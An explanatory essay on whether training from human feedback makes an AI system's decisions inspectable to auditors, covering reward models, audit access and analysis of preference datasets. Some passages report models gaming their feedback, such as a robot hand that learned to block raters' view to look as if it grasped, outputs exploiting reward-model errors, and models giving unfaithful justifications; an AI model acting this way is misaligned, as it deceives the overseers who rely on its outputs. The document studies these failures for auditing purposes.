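# Does human feedback in training make an AI system's decisions easier to inspect?

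## How human feedback enters training, and what there is to inspect

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers apply it mainly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write text one word or word fragment at a time. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes it as the main strategy for preparing such models for release, citing OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat as examples. Some writers hold that, because people supply the judgements, the method also makes a system more transparent, so that a regulator, a court or an auditor can see how it decides. Whether they are right depends on what people contribute to the training and on what it would take to see how the system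 decides.

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI assistant to read claim files and draft decision letters that grant or refuse each claim and give reasons. The agency refuses one claimant's request for housing support, and the claimant wants to know why.

### From raw text to a trained assistant

The assistant begins as a general language model. In pretraining, the developer runs it over a huge collection of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next fragment of text well. The resulting model can continue a half-written decision letter in convincing official language, but it has no particular tendency to apply the right regulation. Developers usually then add supervised fine-tuning. In this case, experienced caseworkers would write good decisions on sample claims, and the model would learn to imitate them. Writing these examples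 gets expensive, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have a single correct answer. People often find it much easier to compare two drafts than to write an ideal one.

The developer has the model write two drafts on the same claim and shows them to a rater, who follows written instructions and picks the better one. The recorded choice is called a preference label, and it holds very little information. Liu and colleagues reproduce a real one from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, perhaps because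 it was correct, because it included the caveat, or because it was longer and more polite. The label would be the same in each case. A rater's choice between two refusal letters is ambiguous in the same way, unless the developer also collects written reasons.

Next the developer fits a reward model, a second model that scores drafts and stands in for the raters from then on. The usual starting point is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

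P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are two drafts on the same claim, and r(A) and r(B) are the scores the reward model gives them. The predicted probability that a rater picks A is P = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a one-point lead for A gives about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead about 88. The developer fits the reward model by making the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means maximising the average of log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the labels.

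The raters' standards are hard to read off the reward model. Its predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. The formula also treats all raters as judging by one scale, although they differ in expertise, attention and values. And the reward model is usually a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number. It condenses the claim and draft into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, 12,288 in GPT-3) and computes the score from that list, so an inspector will not find an explicit rule such as two points for citing the right regulation.

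The last step is optimisation. The assistant drafts decisions on many claims, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm nudges the assistant's weights so that high-scoring drafts become more likely. The objective is:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a claim, y is a draft, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training, π, gives to draft y on claim x. π₀ is the model before this step. E is the average over claims and over the drafts that π writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the same claims and drafts, and it is zero when the two models agree. The positive number τ sets how heavily drift is penalised. Without that penalty, training may push the model towards drafts that exploit errors in the reward model. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, overlong and stylistically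 exaggerated outputs that score well but that people dislike.

This objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of each draft is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ). The ideal trained model is therefore the starting model reweighted by score. In a toy example, the model can write only two refusal letters, one boilerplate and one properly reasoned. If the reasoned letter scores one point higher and τ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of that letter by e², or about 7.4. A starting model that wrote boilerplate nine times in ten would then write the reasoned letter about 45 per cent of the time. A starting model that split evenly between the two would write it about 88 per cent of the time. The raters, labels and reward model are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the starting model. Real training only approximates the exact solution, but its result still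 depends on the starting model.

The objective also has no term for how the model computes a draft from a claim. It contains claims, drafts, scores and probabilities, so two networks whose probabilities match for every draft get the same value, even if one's computation is much harder to follow. RLHF might still make the computation easier to follow as a side effect, but the formula gives no reason to expect this, and it would have to be tested by experiment.

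Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant directly from the labels, treating τ · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) as the score. An auditor would have no separate reward model to inspect, but could calculate the implied score differences from the probabilities given by π and π₀.

### Feedback that does not come from people

Current systems also learn from other sources. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a capable language model replaces the rater in picking the better draft, sometimes by applying principles the developer has written. According to Liu and colleagues, this can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost, though many systems still keep some human supervision to maintain quality. Casper and colleagues note in their 2023 survey that people still control the prompts and that the judging model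 itself learned from human-generated data. They also cite three experiments in which people disagreed with the AI feedback up to 10, 22 and 46 per cent of the time.

For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer and return a reward of 1 or 0. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model, relied on such rewards. A checker for the benefits assistant could confirm the arithmetic in a letter or the existence of a cited regulation. It could hardly assess whether the letter gives fair weight to a claimant's illness, which is why Liu and colleagues treat automatic checks as a complement to RLHF. Where no such check exists, *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preference judgements and rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer) as the two dominant forms of supervision. A rubric at least puts its criteria in writing. When an AI generates the labels, there is one more opaque model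 between the people and the assistant, so an auditor who hears that a system learned from "feedback" needs to find out who or what gave it.

### What a third party could look at

Suppose the refused claimant gets help from a third party, someone who neither built nor operates the assistant, such as a regulator, a court expert or an auditor. She could also try to inspect the decision herself.

One thing to inspect is the feedback record, which consists of the labels, rater instructions, details about the raters, quality checks and reward model that training on human feedback leaves behind. The 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues lists what developers should disclose to the public or to auditors, including how they selected and trained raters, how they chose the examples, how consistent the raters were, and how the reward model handled disagreement. An auditor can use this material to establish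 what the developer rewarded and whose judgement counted. The survey uses such disclosures to report that OpenAI selected raters for agreement with its own researchers, and that roughly half were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals.

Knowing what a developer rewards can be important. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, report that around 2017 one of the objectives behind Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Facebook's data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxicity. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the objective early could at least have asked Facebook to justify it.

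But the feedback record cannot show why this claim failed. Cen and Alur stress that the same training data or training procedure can yield many different models, which may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. The two refusal letters above are a small example. The 2023 survey describes a clearer example of the record's limits, in which researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using human feedback on flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object. The raters could not tell this from grasping, so anyone reading their labels afterwards would have found approvals for grasping.

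The second thing to inspect is the trained model's behaviour, which requires only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs. The claimant's expert could resubmit her file with a different nationality or postcode and see whether she is still refused, or run thousands of files and compare refusal rates. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least this much access. The evidence concerns the system in question, the tests still work if the architecture changes, and the developer's trade secrets stay hidden. They accept that such tests reveal nothing about the developer's intentions or practices.

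Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that the tests don't go very far towards explaining a decision. No finite number of queries can rule out a failure without further assumptions. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and many explanation methods that use only inputs and outputs fail to identify causes reliably. If changing the postcode flips the draft, the expert knows that the postcode made a difference in that file, but not whether the model treated it as a proxy for ethnicity or as a sign that the claim belonged to another office.

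To find that out, she would need to study the decision process, meaning the computation inside the trained model that leads from the claim to the draft. This requires white-box access, which lets her examine and experiment on the model's weights and internal activity. The 2024 paper gives the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Queries alone would only give the auditor more examples, but with white-box access she can test whether a classifier can tell from the model's internal activity that a user has revealed a conservative or liberal leaning. If it can't, she has much stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to that leaning. The benefits expert could search for nationality in the same way. A positive result would be weaker evidence, because a model may represent a fact without using it, so she would then have to alter the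 internal activity and see whether the refusal changes. Such work bears directly on the "why", but it is difficult, and the same paper called scaling a thorough analysis up to large models an open challenge.

White-box access in this sense does not include the feedback record. The 2024 paper classes documentation, data and code separately, as "outside-the-box" access, and an expert may well get one kind of access without the other. The two audit papers disagree less about queries than the title of the second suggests, because Cen and Alur also say that black-box access is not always sufficient. Their main concern is whether a system meets a fixed standard. Queries are good for testing that, but they reach their limits sooner on the claimant's question.

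### Inspectable by whom, and for what

Inspectability is how far a third party with stated access, time and skill can establish why a system decided as it did. The term has no definite meaning unless those conditions are specified. The benefits assistant might be fairly inspectable for a specialist team with the weights and six months to spend, but not at all inspectable for a claimant who has only a letter. Inspectability also depends on the inspector's purpose. A regulator who wants to know whether nationality affects refusals across 10,000 claims needs less than a tribunal that must decide whether it affected one. The inspector's position matters too. Cen and Alur distinguish auditors the organisation hires from those it does not, and a hired auditor's contract may determine what she can examine.

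When the social media platform X published the structure of its recommendation system without the weights, the public learned that half of a user's feed came from accounts the user followed and half from other accounts. Cen and Alur think this kind of structural description may be the most interpretable view of a system that anyone can get. But two models with the same structure can behave very differently, and nobody could have used X's published structure to explain why a particular post appeared.

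Giving users explanations does not make a system inspectable either. The refusal letter may state that the claimant's income exceeds the limit. An inspector can test that claim, but it can be correct in law and still have nothing to do with what produced the refusal. Researchers call the extent to which an explanation reports what actually led to the answer its faithfulness. The 2024 audit paper, citing earlier work, warns that language models' justifications of their own decisions tend not to be faithful.

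Predictability is the easiest of these to confuse with inspectability. A caseworker who has read a thousand drafts may predict nearly every refusal, perhaps by checking for missing payslips. She will be right whether the model is refusing applications for lack of proof or just because the files are short, and she will find out which only when someone submits a long file without payslips.

### Rating drafts and reviewing decisions

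The phrase "human in the loop" blurs the difference between people who help train a system and people who review its decisions in use. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define such a person as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm. They find the same focus in the EU's data protection regulation, which is concerned with a person who takes part when the algorithm is in use, rather than when it is designed or trained. They also call their own definition misleading, because people choose the training data, design the system and frame the question it answers. That is a fair warning to lawmakers, but the narrow definition marks a difference that matters to the claimant. The raters compared drafts on other claims, probably long before hers, and never saw her file, whereas a caseworker doing human review at use has the file and can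 change the outcome before the draft goes out.

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in the loop might play, few of which relate to finding out how the system works. The person might correct errors, take over when the system fails, give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, bear responsibility, stand in for human values, slow things down, preserve a job, or connect the system to its users.

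People can correct a system's errors without knowing how it reached its decisions. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system named MIDAS to flag people for fraud. Without human involvement, it sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unmonitored and, if no reply came, began to garnish wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the case. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not account for the whole gap, and 44 per cent is still a very high error rate. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination. That person can check the file without knowing why MIDAS flagged it.

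The role closest to inspection is giving reasons. Crootof and colleagues write that the person would ideally understand the basis of the algorithm's recommendation and explain it, as French administrative law requires. Otherwise the explanation is "little more than a post hoc rationalization". A tribunal can ask the caseworker why she signed the refusal and cross-examine her, but she cannot explain why the assistant drafted a refusal unless she had some way of studying the assistant.

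## The argument that human involvement makes a system transparent

Ge Wang (2019), who designs software and instruments for computer music, makes this argument in *Humans in the Loop: The Design of Interactive AI Systems*, an essay for Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). He criticises what he calls the Big Red Button, a system that delivers an answer and hides how it got there, and recommends systems that stop along the way for a person to steer. He expects transparency to be one benefit, because a person has to understand each step that involves her before she can take the next action. He adds that because person and machine work side by side, it gets "harder and harder for the process to remain hidden".

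Wang's examples are interactive tools. One of his students proposed a program that rewrites legal documents in plainer language, with a slider for how much jargon to keep. Nick Bryan, a former doctoral student, built an editor that splits a recording into separate instruments. The user draws rough marks on a picture of the sound to show where an instrument such as the bass is prominent, listens to the result, and draws again. Wang also praises Wekinator, a program by Rebecca Fiebrink that musicians train by example. With each tool, users quickly see or hear the effect of their input.

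Others have repeated the claim without the tools. In *Human-in-the-loop (HITL)*, a reference article for the database company EBSCO, Lasky (2025) cites Wang and applies his reasoning to machine learning in general, including jobs such as labelling training data and scoring outputs. Lasky writes that human involvement "inherently makes the whole process more visible". One of Lasky's own examples counts against this. When a cash machine cannot read a deposited cheque, it prompts the customer to type in the details. The customer has to understand the cheque but learns nothing about how the machine reads one.

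For Wang's reasoning to cover a language model trained on preference labels, and to be of any use to a regulator or to the refused benefits claimant, four things have to be true:

1. People must understand something in order to give feedback.
2. What they understand is the decision process.
3. A third party can get at what they understand.
4. Training preserves it, so that it is still true of the finished model.

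Wang does not break the argument down like this. He hardly needs to for his own examples, because the person who gives the feedback is also the one who wants to understand the tool.

### Where people can see what they are correcting

Wekinator learns to turn gestures into sounds or labels. A musician moves in front of a webcam or handles a sensor, specifies the output for that movement, and waits a few seconds while the program fits a model. Then she plays, notices where the response is wrong, changes the examples and retrains. Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011), in *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, studied seven composers, 21 students and a professional cellist who worked this way. On average, the students tried out their models by hand 4.8 times per task but ran cross-validation, an automatic test on held-back training examples, only once.

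The cellist's experience is good evidence for Wang's argument. She was training classifiers to recognise her bowing from a bow with built-in sensors, and she rated each version from 1 to 10 after playing with it. In four of the six tasks that took at least three rounds of training, her ratings tended to fall as the cross-validation score rose. In one of the four, an early training set had the wrong label on every example of one class. Fiebrink and colleagues think that in the other three she had unknowingly varied something else along with the bowing, such as the string she was playing, so the model learned the wrong concept. Cross-validation could not detect these errors because the held-back examples had the same flaws. She found them by playing with the models, fixed them, and eventually rated all four models 10.

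But the cellist mostly learned how the model behaved. She knew when it failed and could often work out what was wrong with her examples, without having to examine how it computed a label. The composers valued models that surprised them, and some deliberately added examples to make a model more complex. So in Wang's own example, people gave useful feedback without understanding the decision process. This worked for the cellist because she could try any gesture, got an answer at once, and was going to perform with the model herself. A regulator would have had to ask her to find out what she had learned.

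Some tools do show their decision process on screen. EluciDebug, a prototype by Todd Kulesza and colleagues, sorts messages by topic. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) describes how the program shows the complete list of words it uses to make predictions and lets the user add or remove words to improve them. All four premises are nearly true here. The user edits the list the program uses to decide, the edits change what it does next, and anyone else can read the same list. But such a display can still confuse people. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of such tools for language software, recommends checking that explanations give people an accurate understanding. It mentions users who could not see why the absence of some words would make a model more certain.

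A deep neural network has no such list. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) tried to get a similar effect with a method they call explanatory interactive learning. The model gives an answer with an explanation, and a person can correct both. The method is mainly meant to catch cases where the model gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

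Their main test used 2,410 images of discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some from plants the team had inoculated with a leaf disease. The discs lay on agar, a nutrient jelly. A network trained only on the labels told the two groups apart with 99 per cent accuracy (averaged over the groups) on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than ordinary photographs. The researchers found this suspicious and applied Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the regions that mattered most to an answer. For inoculated leaves, the maps highlighted the agar, even when disease spots were visible on the leaf. The agar under those discs reflected light differently, so the network could get the answer right without using the leaf.

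A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason. The team marked the leaf tissue in every image and retrained the network from the same initial weights, with an extra penalty. Apart from a routine term that keeps the weights small, training now minimised:

errors on the labels + λ · Σ (influence of each background region on the answer)²

The sum runs over the background regions, λ sets how strong the penalty is, and influence is how much the answer would change if the network's internal activity for that region changed slightly. After retraining, the heat maps highlighted the leaf, and often the disease spots on it. Accuracy dropped to 95 per cent.

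The heat maps alone would be weak evidence of success, because the team also chose λ by looking at them. The researchers got stronger evidence by replacing the background of the test images with an average value, so that the network could no longer use the agar to classify them. With one choice of average, the original network scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing, while the corrected one scored 82. With another choice, the scores were 81 and 87. On ordinary colour images the method did worse, and none of the penalty strengths the team tried made the network ignore the background completely. The method also depends on faithful explanations, which Schramowski and colleagues call a matter of very active research for deep networks.

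This is the best case for Wang's argument in a modern kind of model. Human involvement made the decision process easier to inspect, but only because the biologist saw an account of that process and could correct it. In active learning, an older method, the model picks examples and a person only labels them. Schramowski and colleagues call that "completely opaque" to the person.

### What a rater understands

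RLHF in its usual form is closer to active learning than to the sugar beet experiment. The rater reads a claim and two draft letters and picks one. To do this conscientiously, she must understand the drafts and probably some of the regulations. But her screen shows nothing about the computation that produced either draft, and she could do the job equally well if a caseworker had typed both.

Reasons in the drafts don't help her much, because she has no record of what happened inside the model to compare them with.

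Schramowski and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 106 people that illustrates how little an AI's answers show about the rule it has learned. Participants watched a simulated AI learn to classify tiny black-and-white images, where the correct rule was that both top corners had to be white. Its accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent. One group saw only the AI's answers and the correct labels, and their trust that it had learned the right rule rose along with its accuracy. Another group also saw red dots on the two pixels that supposedly mattered most, and the dots settled on a wrong pair. This group's trust did not rise significantly, even though every answer was correct by the end. The questionnaire measured trust rather than understanding, but only the people who saw the dots had any means of noticing a wrong rule.

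A rater may not need to understand much even of the outputs. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) gave 50 online participants a standard RLHF task, showing them a context and two AI responses side by side. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Some of the mismatch is presumably honest disagreement, but hasty and careful choices produce the same kind of label, and training uses both.

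### Getting the rater's reasons to a third party

An auditor would like to know what a rater was looking for in a good letter. The rater knows this, but a preference label doesn't record it. The auditor would have to find her and ask, or rely on written reasons if the developer collected them at the time.

Wang quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. He uses it to explain the appeal of deep learning, which can pick up patterns, such as an artist's style, that people recognise but cannot put into rules. The remark is also a problem for his claim about transparency, because if people can't fully state the standards they apply, involving them in training does not record those standards.

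Wu's experiment suggests that written reasons can be misleading as well as incomplete. On a fifth of the trials, four per participant, the page after the choice labelled the rejected response as the participant's selection and asked for a justification. Participants missed 91 per cent of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rival answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

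However, some of the justifications fitted the original choice better than the swapped one, and 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness that something was going on. The justification page also hid the other response, so an auditor who showed raters both responses again might get better answers. People may also describe their reasons well enough when nobody has tricked them. Still, an auditor reading a file of fluent justifications could not assume that they had anything to do with the choices, and in Wu's data the justifications for undetected swaps did not differ in length or timing from the genuine ones.

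### Two rewards that fit the same labels

Even raters who know exactly what they want, and can say so, have to convey it to the reward model through their choices. Suppose the raters of the refusal letters want good sourcing, meaning that a letter cites the evidence and the regulation behind the decision, and do not care about length. But in every pair they see, the better-sourced letter also happens to be longer, so they always choose the longer letter.

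Now compare two reward models. One gives a letter 1 point for being long and nothing for its sources. The other gives 1 point for being well sourced and nothing for length. On every training pair both give the preferred letter a lead of 1 point, and under the Bradley–Terry formula both therefore predict the rater's label with a probability of 0.73. More labels of the same sort cannot separate them. The difference shows up on a pair that the raters never saw, a short sourced letter against a long unsourced one:

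| Points for length | Points for sourcing | Predicted choice of long sourced over short unsourced | Predicted choice of short sourced over long unsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.73 | 0.01 |

Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training pairs equally well, including weights that punish good sourcing. (If the labels are unanimous, a higher total fits better, but different weights with the same total still fit equally well.) The training method determines which weights the developer gets. One common method penalises large weights. In this example, it would split the points evenly and rate both options in the unseen pair the same, although no rater said they were equally good.

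The optimisation step then widens the gap. If the starting model is equally likely to write the short sourced letter or the long unsourced one, and the drift penalty τ is 0.5, the ideal trained model would write the short sourced letter 88 per cent of the time under the sourcing reward and 12 per cent under the length reward, although both rewards fit the labels equally well.

Real drafts differ in many ways. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) represents each option as a list of 4,096 numbers, any of which might influence a person's choice. It gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that she wanted small classes or a liberal arts education, and don't consider that she might have preferred Brown because it comes earlier in the alphabet. The standard preference model doesn't include these assumptions, so it treats all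 the differences as equally plausible causes.

### What more labels could settle

In the two-feature example, the developer can easily remedy this by generating short sourced letters and long unsourced ones and asking raters to compare them. Each rater who picks the short letter multiplies the odds in favour of the sourcing reward over the length reward by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and each rater who picks the long one divides the odds by the same amount. If 15 out of 20 choose the short letter, the odds come to about 22,000 to one. But someone has to suspect that length matters before the developer can design this test. And if the well-sourced letters also have a more formal tone, the developer can't tell from these labels whether raters prefer the tone or the sourcing.

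Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what would remain ambiguous about the reward with unlimited data. They consider raters who compare whole sequences of actions and whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Such comparisons cannot determine the reward in situations that cannot arise. They also cannot detect certain ways of moving reward between the steps of a sequence that leave the difference in total reward between any two complete sequences unchanged. For a one-step task like drafting a letter, this second ambiguity just means that every draft on the same claim could get the same bonus without affecting the comparisons.

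Neither ambiguity matters if the developer only wants the best behaviour in the environment where the raters made their comparisons. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) notes that when raters observe everything relevant, such comparisons completely determine the optimal behaviour, though not necessarily the reward.

The result depends on raters making mistakes. How often they choose the worse of two options shows how close the options are in value. If raters never erred, their choices would show only which option is better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives small examples in which raters compare short stretches of behaviour without error, and two different reward functions produce the same preferences but make different actions optimal.

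Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, datasets are finite and people do not follow the formula exactly. They also point out that no guarantee holds when the trained system meets situations very different from those that could arise in training. There, the learned reward depends mostly on the built-in tendencies of the learning algorithm. The refusal letters are a small example of this problem. Confusing length with sourcing does no harm while the two go together, but it starts to matter when a letter is short and well sourced.

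Researchers can also ask people for more than a choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option in a set, condensed these into ten named dimensions such as privacy or emotional depth, and estimated each person's preferences on those dimensions. Participants made 20 choices about moral dilemmas or films. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what the preference model had inferred from it and could correct them. This is close to what Wang had in mind, since people were editing the preference model's inferences.

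Among the 146 people who judged dilemmas and could confirm or delete the statements, these corrections raised the accuracy of predictions on held-out choices by 4.5 percentage points. The same kind of corrections did not improve predictions for the 151 people who judged films, although predictions improved by 2.6 points for a separate film group who could adjust each statement on a five-level scale. Yet the 151 clearly preferred the summaries of their tastes that incorporated their corrections. People can evidently prefer a corrected summary that predicts their choices no better, so an auditor should test such a summary before relying on it. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not run the experiment on responses from language models, which RLHF raters judge. When they applied the method to such responses without participants, 15 named dimensions captured only 6 per cent of the variation between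 the responses.

### From a known reward to the trained model

Suppose everyone agrees that the reward is exactly one point for proper sourcing. The auditor knows what training favoured, but she still doesn't know how the assistant decides a claim. One model might compare the claimant's income with the legal limit and cite the rule it applied. Another might refuse the claim because the file is short, then find a regulation to justify the refusal. If both models write the same letters for the training claims, the training objective doesn't favour either one, because it doesn't depend on how a letter is computed.

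The sugar beet study is the nearest real evidence. Its labels recorded whether each leaf was healthy or inoculated, so the target was fully known. Two networks with the same design and starting weights both reached high accuracy, but one relied largely on the agar and the other on the leaf. The second network was trained with the biologist's corrections as well as the labels, so the study compares two training procedures and doesn't isolate chance differences between models. It does show that the labels were compatible with both processes, and that training on the labels alone produced the one a biologist would reject. These networks were image classifiers trained on correct answers. A language model trained through RLHF learns from a less direct signal, so there is no obvious reason to expect the labels to determine its decision process any more fully.

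More data can rule out particular processes. In another of Schramowski and colleagues' tests, each picture of a piece of clothing had a small patch in one corner whose shade indicated the correct label during training but was random in the test. A network trained on these pictures scored 97 per cent on the training images and 48 per cent on the test images. Adding one copy of each training image with the patch randomised raised the test score to 82 per cent, and adding three raised it to 85. The copies were ordinary labelled examples, so labels alone were enough to break the network's reliance on the patch once somebody had identified it. In the experiment, a simulated annotator identified it without error by correcting explanations of the model's answers. The rater of refusal letters sees no such explanation. If the assistant has learned to refuse short files, she will go on approving its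 well-sourced refusals until she happens to get a short file with a valid claim.

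## What feedback data and reward models reveal

One preference label shows very little about what a rater wanted, and studying all of them together may not tell an auditor much more. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, notes that RLHF typically uses at least tens of thousands of labels, which often remain private. It adds that even published labels "do not shed much light on AI training objectives", because nobody can feasibly understand or summarise the combined effect of so much information.

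Suppose the developer of the benefits assistant gives an auditor 20,000 labelled pairs of letters. In 2022, she could have read a few hundred and noticed that raters seemed to like letters with headings, but she would probably not have known whether this held for the rest. Researchers have since automated much of this reading.

### Summarising a whole dataset

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for summarising a dataset without deciding in advance what to look for. An embedding model turns each response into a long list of numbers, so that responses with similar content get similar lists. For each pair of responses, the researchers subtract one list from the other to get a numerical record of how the two differ. People can't read these records directly, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder on them, which is a small network that reconstructs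 each difference from a limited set of features. They allow it 32 features per dataset and about four per pair. Because there are so few, the features tend to capture differences that recur across many pairs, such as one response using emojis while the other doesn't.

Next, a language model reads five pairs of responses in which a feature is especially strong and writes a short description of what sets the responses apart. To check the description, another language model uses it to judge which response shows the feature more in each of 300 other pairs. If these judgements don't correlate significantly with the feature's measured strength, the researchers drop the feature.

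Only the last step uses the raters' choices. For each feature, the researchers fit a logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z measures how much more strongly A shows the feature than B does, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the labels. The auditor is mainly interested in β. If it is 0.4, an increase of one standard deviation in z multiplies the odds that raters choose A by e^0.4, or about 1.5, provided the lengths stay the same. The researchers include length because raters often favour longer answers, and anything that tends to accompany length would otherwise look like a preference of its own. (This only works if the data contain enough pairs in which the two come apart, which the sourced and unsourced letters of the earlier example did not.)

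Even without the labels, the features show which preferences a dataset could have recorded. Raters for PRISM and for another dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and varied mostly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, so they varied more in content, for instance between practical steps and advice about mindset. An auditor of the benefits assistant could use the same analysis to look for gaps. If no two letters in the data differ in how they treat a claimant's illness, the reward model cannot have learned anything about illness from the labels, whatever instructions the raters received.

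### What the raters rewarded

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, and the table gives some of the results. Each figure is the change in a response's predicted chance of being chosen when it has the feature, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
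| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

In HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, raters preferred responses that refused violent or illegal requests. On LMArena, a public website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, refusal had the largest effect of any feature, and it made an answer less likely to win. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs behind this result and found that the refusals were mostly correct responses to toxic requests, while the answers that beat them often contained unsafe material. Developers commonly mix such datasets, so one assistant may learn from contradictory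 labels.

To see whether the refusal feature affects what a reward model learns, the researchers trained one on the original LMArena labels and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. It picked the right response 8.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the feature was strongest and trained again. The score rose to 46.2 per cent, with no detectable loss on the other parts of the benchmark. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because changing labels chosen using the feature changed the reward model as predicted.

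The summaries can also help an auditor decide what to look for in the trained model. Since raters in HH-RLHF marked down uncertainty, a model trained on their choices might learn to sound confident even without good grounds. Movva and colleagues note that earlier work had found this kind of overconfidence after training on HH-RLHF. If the raters of the benefits letters also marked down any admission that the evidence was unclear, an auditor would know to test the assistant with borderline claims.

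So Bai and colleagues were too pessimistic about summarising labels. Movva and colleagues also tested how good the summaries are in several ways.

### How much a summary captures

The researchers tested how well the features predict the labels, using the area under the curve (AUC). Given one random pair in which the rater chose response A and another in which the rater chose B, the AUC is the probability that the predictor gives A a higher chance of winning in the first pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Averaged over the datasets, the 32 features reached 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels. The researchers treat 0.766 as an estimate of the best possible score, since people's choices are too noisy to predict perfectly.

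The features therefore improved on guessing by 0.172 and the reward model by 0.266. The ratio is about 65 per cent, though the paper reports 67. The features thus recover about two-thirds of what a reward model can predict, not two-thirds of the raters' choices, since the reward model also fails to predict many of those. The remaining third of what the reward model predicts is a problem for an auditor, because it went into training and she has no description of it.

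Another test compared the features with reasons that raters in Community Alignment had written for their choices. The method had not used these reasons. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the rater's explanation matched any of the four features active in that pair. It found a match for 60.4 per cent of the explanations, compared with 33.3 per cent when the researchers substituted four inactive features. The gap shows that the features capture something raters also mention. But because a third of the explanations matched inactive features, a match by itself is weak evidence. Raters' explanations are also a doubtful standard to test against, as Wu's experiment with swapped choices showed. Three machine-learning researchers from outside the team rated all 47 predictive features they reviewed as interpretable and 41 as helpful, though a regulator without their training might find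 them harder to use.

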